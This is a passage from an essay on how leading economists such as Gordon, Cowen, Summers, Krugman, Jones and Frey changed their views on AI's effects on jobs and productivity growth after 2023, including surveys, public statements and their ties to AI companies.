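The result of Gordon and Brynjolfsson's bet won't distinguish between these possibilities. Brynjolfsson wins the same $400 whether productivity grows by 1.1 or 10 per cent a year until the end of 2029. The bet between Moll and MacAskill, with its threshold of 15 per cent, is a much better test of a takeoff. MacAskill's side could lose all of the $60,000 listed in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) even if productivity grows fast enough for Brynjolfsson to win.

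## How economists changed position after 2023

Since 2023 economists have revised their opinions of AI far more than their growth forecasts. Several once doubted that AI would matter soon but now expect it to change or replace a large share of office jobs. Most still forecast growth between the recent rate and that of an ordinary boom.

These views are compatible because even slow growth depends on a steady supply of new technology. In early 2024 John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested that AI might simply be the "new thing" that keeps productivity growing by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, according to Axios' *The case for skepticism on AI productivity gains* (2024). For example, if the gains from older technologies shrank to 0.7 percentage points a year and AI added 0.6, productivity would grow by 1.3 per cent, the rate Gordon forecast in 2014. AI would then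 account for almost half of productivity growth, even though growth had not accelerated.

### Gordon on office jobs

Gordon gave a talk titled "A Skeptical View" at the New York Fed in February 2024. A year later he told Marketplace that AI was "not going to be a revolution". He expected it to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers had. He said smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with aeroplanes. He also doubted that AI could currently automate enough tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. This argument has the same weakness as his 2016 case against robots, because in both he judged a technology's future by what it could do at the time.

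By May 2026 Gordon expected much more disruption. He predicted that AI would transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar jobs within five years, according to the Cypriot news site Philenews. Its report was a Greek adaptation of a Bloomberg Businessweek article by Stacey Vanek Smith, part of which appears in English in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026). Gordon compared AI to Microsoft Excel, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s before it created better-paid ones for financial analysts.

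Gordon has changed his mind about how quickly AI will replace jobs. In 2016 he thought AI was arriving at a glacial pace, and in 2018 he still expected it to replace jobs gradually. What his new prediction implies for growth depends on how many of the jobs disappear. Korinek and colleagues put 62 per cent of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so a third of white-collar jobs is about 21 per cent of all jobs. The table shows how much productivity would rise if companies produced the same output with less labour.

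| What happens to the affected jobs | Rise in output per hour after five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All remain, and AI saves 10% of the working time | 2% | 0.4% |
| A quarter disappear, and AI saves 10% of the time in the rest | 7% | 1.4% |
| All disappear | 26% | 4.7% |

The first row would fit easily with his old forecast of slow growth. The second would bring a boom like that of 1995–2004. Even the third, added to normal growth of 1.3 per cent, would bring growth to only 6 per cent a year, and would require companies to eliminate about a fifth of all jobs by 2031.

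Gordon's comparison with Excel suggests something near the top of the table. He has always said that computers transformed office work but raised productivity growth for only about eight years. He can expect the same of AI without giving up his theory. Workers who lose office jobs may also move into care or hospitality, where lower productivity would reduce the national gain.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, divides opinion about AI and jobs into three camps. "The alarmed" expect AI to replace much of white-collar labour over about the next decade, while "the patient" expect it to gradually displace some workers and help others. Gordon, for years the best-known skeptic of new technology among economists, could now belong to either of these two camps.

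### Cowen and the slow half of the economy

Cowen has gone much further than Gordon in his view of AI. He says the great stagnation has ended, as he predicted in 2011 it eventually would. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote on his blog that he considered it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He didn't propose a test but suggested that readers ask the model a lot of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

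His growth forecast is modest by comparison. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025, he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* that Cowen gave the same figure at an AI conference in New York in May 2026. He expected growth to rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and contrasted this with the 20 or 40 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley predict. AI had improved a great deal in the 16 months between these statements, and Cowen had declared that AGI had arrived, but his forecast didn't change, so it evidently depends very little on how capable AI is.

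Cowen's explanation is that 40 to 50 per cent of American GDP, namely government, higher education, health care and non-profit organisations, will be "very slow to adjust". His favourite example is universities. He complained that they worry about students using AI to cheat on tasks that students will no longer have to do themselves in two or three years.

These slow sectors alone can't explain a forecast as low as Cowen's. Suppose they make up 45 per cent of the economy and their productivity never improves. If productivity in the other 55 per cent grew by 10 per cent a year, national productivity would still grow by 5.5 per cent a year at first. The Baumol effect would gradually lower that rate, but it would take many years to fall to 2.5 per cent. To add half a point to national growth, AI would have to raise annual growth in the faster-moving part of the economy by only 0.9 points. Cowen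 must therefore also expect ordinary companies to gain fairly little from AI, or to gain from it slowly.

He still thinks half a point of extra growth matters, particularly for the American national debt of $39 trillion. After 30 years, an economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year is about 16 per cent larger than it would be at 2 per cent, and a larger economy can carry more debt. But faster growth should also raise interest rates. In the formula that Chow and colleagues used, with σ at 1, half a point of extra growth raises the real interest rate by half a point. The government would then pay more interest on its debt, so it would benefit mainly if its tax revenue grew faster than its other spending.

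Eli Dourado, an economist who writes about technology policy, made a related argument in early 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. He had been hopeful at the end of 2020, when he listed inventions, from new vaccines to geothermal energy, that might end the stagnation if regulators allowed them. In his essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, he warned that AI could change daily life without raising productivity much, as the internet had. He thought that regulation held back housing, energy, transport and health care, which are large parts of the economy, more than any shortage of intelligence did. For example, software that designs a better apartment block doesn't help if the city refuses permission to build it.

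Dourado's and Cowen's lists of slow sectors overlap less than they seem to, since only health care is on both. Cowen's sectors consist largely of organisations that can survive without becoming more efficient. Many companies in Dourado's sectors would build more if the law allowed it, so changing the law could speed up growth quickly. Regulation does not explain all of the delay on either list. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale points out in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) that many hospitals kept patients' records on paper for decades after they could have switched to computers.

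Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly blog on AI, has been one of Cowen's most persistent critics. He mainly objects that Cowen treats AI as one more tool for existing institutions to absorb at their own pace. An AI that could do most of what people do could also look for ways around the bottlenecks, or help run new organisations that compete with the slow ones.

This objection is strongest where customers can go elsewhere. A student who finds an AI tutor more useful than a lecture doesn't have to wait for the university to change its teaching. The objection is weaker where the law protects the slow institution. Nobody can set up a rival tax office, and a new drug needs approval even if a brilliant AI developed it. Institutions can also move fast when they have no choice, so slow adoption in the past doesn't prove that adoption can't speed up. Gimbel's other example is video meetings, which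 companies ignored for years and then adopted because of the pandemic.

Cowen has also changed his mind about who will gain. In 2013 he expected people who worked well with intelligent software to prosper and many others to see their wages stagnate or fall. He now thinks that Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners have the most to lose, because they spent decades mastering skills that AI makes cheap. He expects the winners to be people who take the initiative and work out how to use AI, including immigrants and workers in developing countries who never had access to elite careers. He also expects charm and physical presence to become more valuable and "the egghead class" to lose status, but he doesn't expect mass unemployment.

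### Summers and Krugman

Summers's stagnation argument was about demand, so AI didn't directly contradict it. But AI did undermine one of his reasons for expecting weak investment, that digital companies like WhatsApp needed hardly any equipment. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips.

Larry Summers joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, as part of the settlement that brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and resigned two years later over his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. While on the board, he said that AI might eventually replace almost all forms of human labour and could be the biggest economic event since the Industrial Revolution, but he told people not to expect a productivity miracle within the next few years.

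These statements are hard to test because the long-run one has no date and the short-run one would be true if productivity carried on as before. They do show how much his focus had changed. In 2013 he worried that companies had too little to invest in, and ten years later he was discussing machines that might do nearly every job. Rogoff, who had disagreed with him about the causes of slow growth, had also become optimistic about AI by 2024.

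Krugman has been more cautious, perhaps because an earlier forecast of his proved embarrassing. In 1998 he predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He was badly wrong about daily life and business, though productivity growth did slow again at almost exactly that time. In March 2023 he wrote in the *New York Times* that the new language models probably shouldn't change economic projections for the next decade very much, though he thought they did improve the prospects for growth after that.

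Krugman was no more willing to give a number in 2026 than he had been three years earlier. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (Krugman, 2026), he wrote that AI was "certainly not a passing fad" but that nobody knew how it would affect the economy. He thought electricity was a good historical model, but objected to how other commentators relied on it. He argued that they should give equal weight to the computer boom, which ended early, and to the decades after the Second World War, when productivity grew fast without any radical new technology.

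Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on which historical example they use. If AI affects productivity as computers did, productivity might grow by 2.8 per cent a year instead of 1.5 for a decade and then slow down, leaving output per hour about 14 per cent higher than otherwise. People would be noticeably richer, but forecasters in the 2040s could be writing about stagnation again. The post-war boom suggests that productivity can grow fast without a great invention, so a boom in the 2020s wouldn't prove that AI had caused it.

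### Jones on growth and catastrophe

Charles Jones has changed the questions he studies more than his forecast. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), he showed that if the population shrinks, his own theory of ideas implies that living standards settle at a fixed level because there are fewer and fewer researchers. This was as pessimistic as anything Gordon had written, although it concerned a much more distant future.

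In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction from AI would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A society might rationally accept a substantial risk if that value falls slowly, but if it falls quickly, people who are already comfortable should accept hardly any, because consuming more is worth far less to them than staying alive. The calculation changes if AI also cures diseases, because people are then risking some years of life to gain others, and extra years don't lose value in the same way.

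In a later paper, Jones concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing this risk could be justified, even if people cared nothing about future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion, not far below what the five largest technology companies invested in 2025.

Jones still thinks weak links will keep AI's effect on growth modest for a decade or two. His work since 2023 shows why a forecast alone is a poor guide to how seriously an economist takes AI. If he thought there was a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth or a catastrophe, that would hardly change his central forecast but would greatly change his view of what governments should do.

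### Economists who remain pessimistic about growth

Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize for his work on unemployment, has become less hopeful about AI and productivity. In April 2023 he told Bloomberg that tools like ChatGPT could raise productivity enough to allow a four-day week. In July 2026 he told Bloomberg that AI was unlikely to return Western economies to the fast productivity growth of an earlier era. TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the later interview, reports that he saw almost no evidence so far of AI clearly raising productivity.

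According to the headline of that account, AI will not match the prosperity of the 1980s. That would be a high standard for Europe, where productivity was still growing fairly fast in that decade, but a low one for the United States, where productivity grew about 1.5 per cent a year then and has grown faster since 2019. Pissarides also addressed different questions in his two statements. In 2023 he described what the technology could make possible, and in 2026 he described what he expected to happen.

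Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University is an even clearer example of an economist who takes AI seriously but expects little growth from it. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, a figure that newspapers repeated for years. Frey (2026) wrote in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that we would be fortunate if AI matched even the short computer boom. He attributed this to a bottleneck that AI creates and earlier digital tools largely avoided, not to any weakness in the technology.

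Frey also challenged the recent productivity figures. Official labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but he reported that the San Francisco Fed's adjusted measure had grown by only 0.2 per cent over the year. These figures cover different periods. Over the year to that quarter, the official measure grew by 2.5 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August data, so the like-for-like gap is wider than the one Frey described. Most of the growth in 2025 may therefore not last, although this is only one year of a volatile series.

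### What changed their minds

Economists who changed their opinion of AI mostly did so because of what they saw it do rather than economic statistics. Alex Imas told the *New York Times*, in the article reprinted by the Oman Observer, that ChatGPT had not seemed likely to transform the economy in 2022 because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step, and began to think of AI as an event on the scale of the industrial revolution, or larger. Even so, he and Moll now expect growth of 4 to 5 per cent, not 10.

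Others changed position in early 2026 because of AI agents and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution realised that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates. She thought more senior work, such as dealing with clients, was safe for now, but that people who could do their jobs alone at a computer were in trouble.

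Experience like this is good evidence of what AI can do, particularly in an economist's work, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the whole economy. Economists are among the workers most exposed to AI because they read, write and analyse data for a living, and they can start using a new tool without regulatory approval or changes to a physical workplace. They may have underestimated AI before they used it, and now they may overestimate how quickly a hospital or a building company could benefit.

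Daniel Rock, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, said that AI had not yet affected the labour market or radically changed companies' productivity, but that he thought it would. Brynjolfsson was more confident about the timing. His theory of delayed payoffs is based on technologies that took decades to pay off, but he now says he doesn't expect AI to take that long. He had told Marketplace in 2025 that AI should pay off much sooner than electricity did because its users need no specialised hardware or skills. The shorter timeline makes his position easier to test. However, his argument assumes that the need for new equipment caused much of the delay in the past, whereas in his own research he attributed it mainly to the slow work of reorganising companies, which AI may not speed up.

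### The profession as a whole

Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey gives the best picture of what economists in general expect over the next five and 25 years. Most thought AI would make the economy grow a little faster but stay close to its historical pattern, according to the Oman Observer. They considered very rapid progress in AI unlikely but plausible. If it happened, they expected faster growth, greater inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

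The growth experts in the older survey that Davidson cited might not have thought about AI. The economists in the new survey did consider it and still forecast fairly ordinary growth, so inattention can't be the main reason that economists don't predict a takeoff. They think one is unlikely, at least within 25 years.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed people who work in the AI industry, and their expectations were fairly similar to the economists'. This is surprising because the heads of AI companies often predict enormous changes. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within years, and the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that it would replace 80 per cent of all jobs by 2030. But people who expect growth of 3 per cent have little reason to write about it, and newspapers have little reason to quote them, so Amodei and Khosla are probably not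 typical of their industry.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement, "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They urged economists, politicians and technology companies to start preparing. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg 2026) takes its title from Korinek, one of the organisers, who said it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next. Acemoglu also signed, although he had earlier called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless".

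The signatories committed themselves to less than their number suggests, since an economist who expects a good boom and one who expects a takeoff could both sign the statement. "May" and "could" allow someone to sign who thinks a transformation has only a 5 per cent chance. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also imprecise. It could mean doubling income per head in 20 years, which would take growth of 3.5 per cent a year, or repeating in 20 years the twentyfold rise in American output per hour since the Civil War, which would take 16 per cent.

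The statement is better evidence of a change in what respectable economists are willing to discuss. In the 2014 Chicago poll, several panelists objected to making any long-range predictions about technology. Twelve years later, some of the most senior economists were asking their colleagues to study an outcome that most of them still considered unlikely.

Publishing has changed in the same way. In 2019, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the most influential American network of academic economists, published a volume on AI that included chapters by Aghion, Jones and Jones on growth explosions and by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the productivity paradox. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026) is an NBER volume entirely about the case in which AI transforms the economy.

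Pascual Restrepo of Yale, Acemoglu's frequent co-author on automation, wrote one of the papers for this NBER project. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, an assumption that economists of his standing rarely started from a decade earlier. Computers eventually take over every task that growth depends on, and output then rises in proportion to computing power, much as it does in the simple model where output is A × K. People may still do other work, and their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo doesn't predict when or whether computers will be able to do all this work.

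Two of the volume's three editors, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also organised the July statement, and both took AI seriously long before most of their colleagues. The volume therefore shows that the profession now accepts the subject, but not that it has adopted the editors' views. In 2026 Korinek was still unusual among economists in being willing to consider AI that is better than people at every task. He called other economists' reluctance "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea".

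### Ties to AI companies

Some of the economists who speak most often about AI's promise have a financial or professional interest in it. Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic in 2026. Jones remained an academic but was one of Korinek's co-authors on the growth scenarios that Anthropic published. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July statement.

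AI companies benefit when investors and customers believe that their products will transform the economy, so these ties are a reason to check such forecasts against work by people without ties to the companies. But the ties don't explain the forecasts very well. Korinek was writing about explosive growth years before Anthropic hired him, and Brynjolfsson was arguing with Gordon in 2013, long before there was much money in AI consulting. Companies probably choose economists who already agree with them more often than they change anyone's mind. Summers played down the chance of a quick productivity miracle while he sat on OpenAI's board, even though the company's investors would have preferred a more optimistic view.
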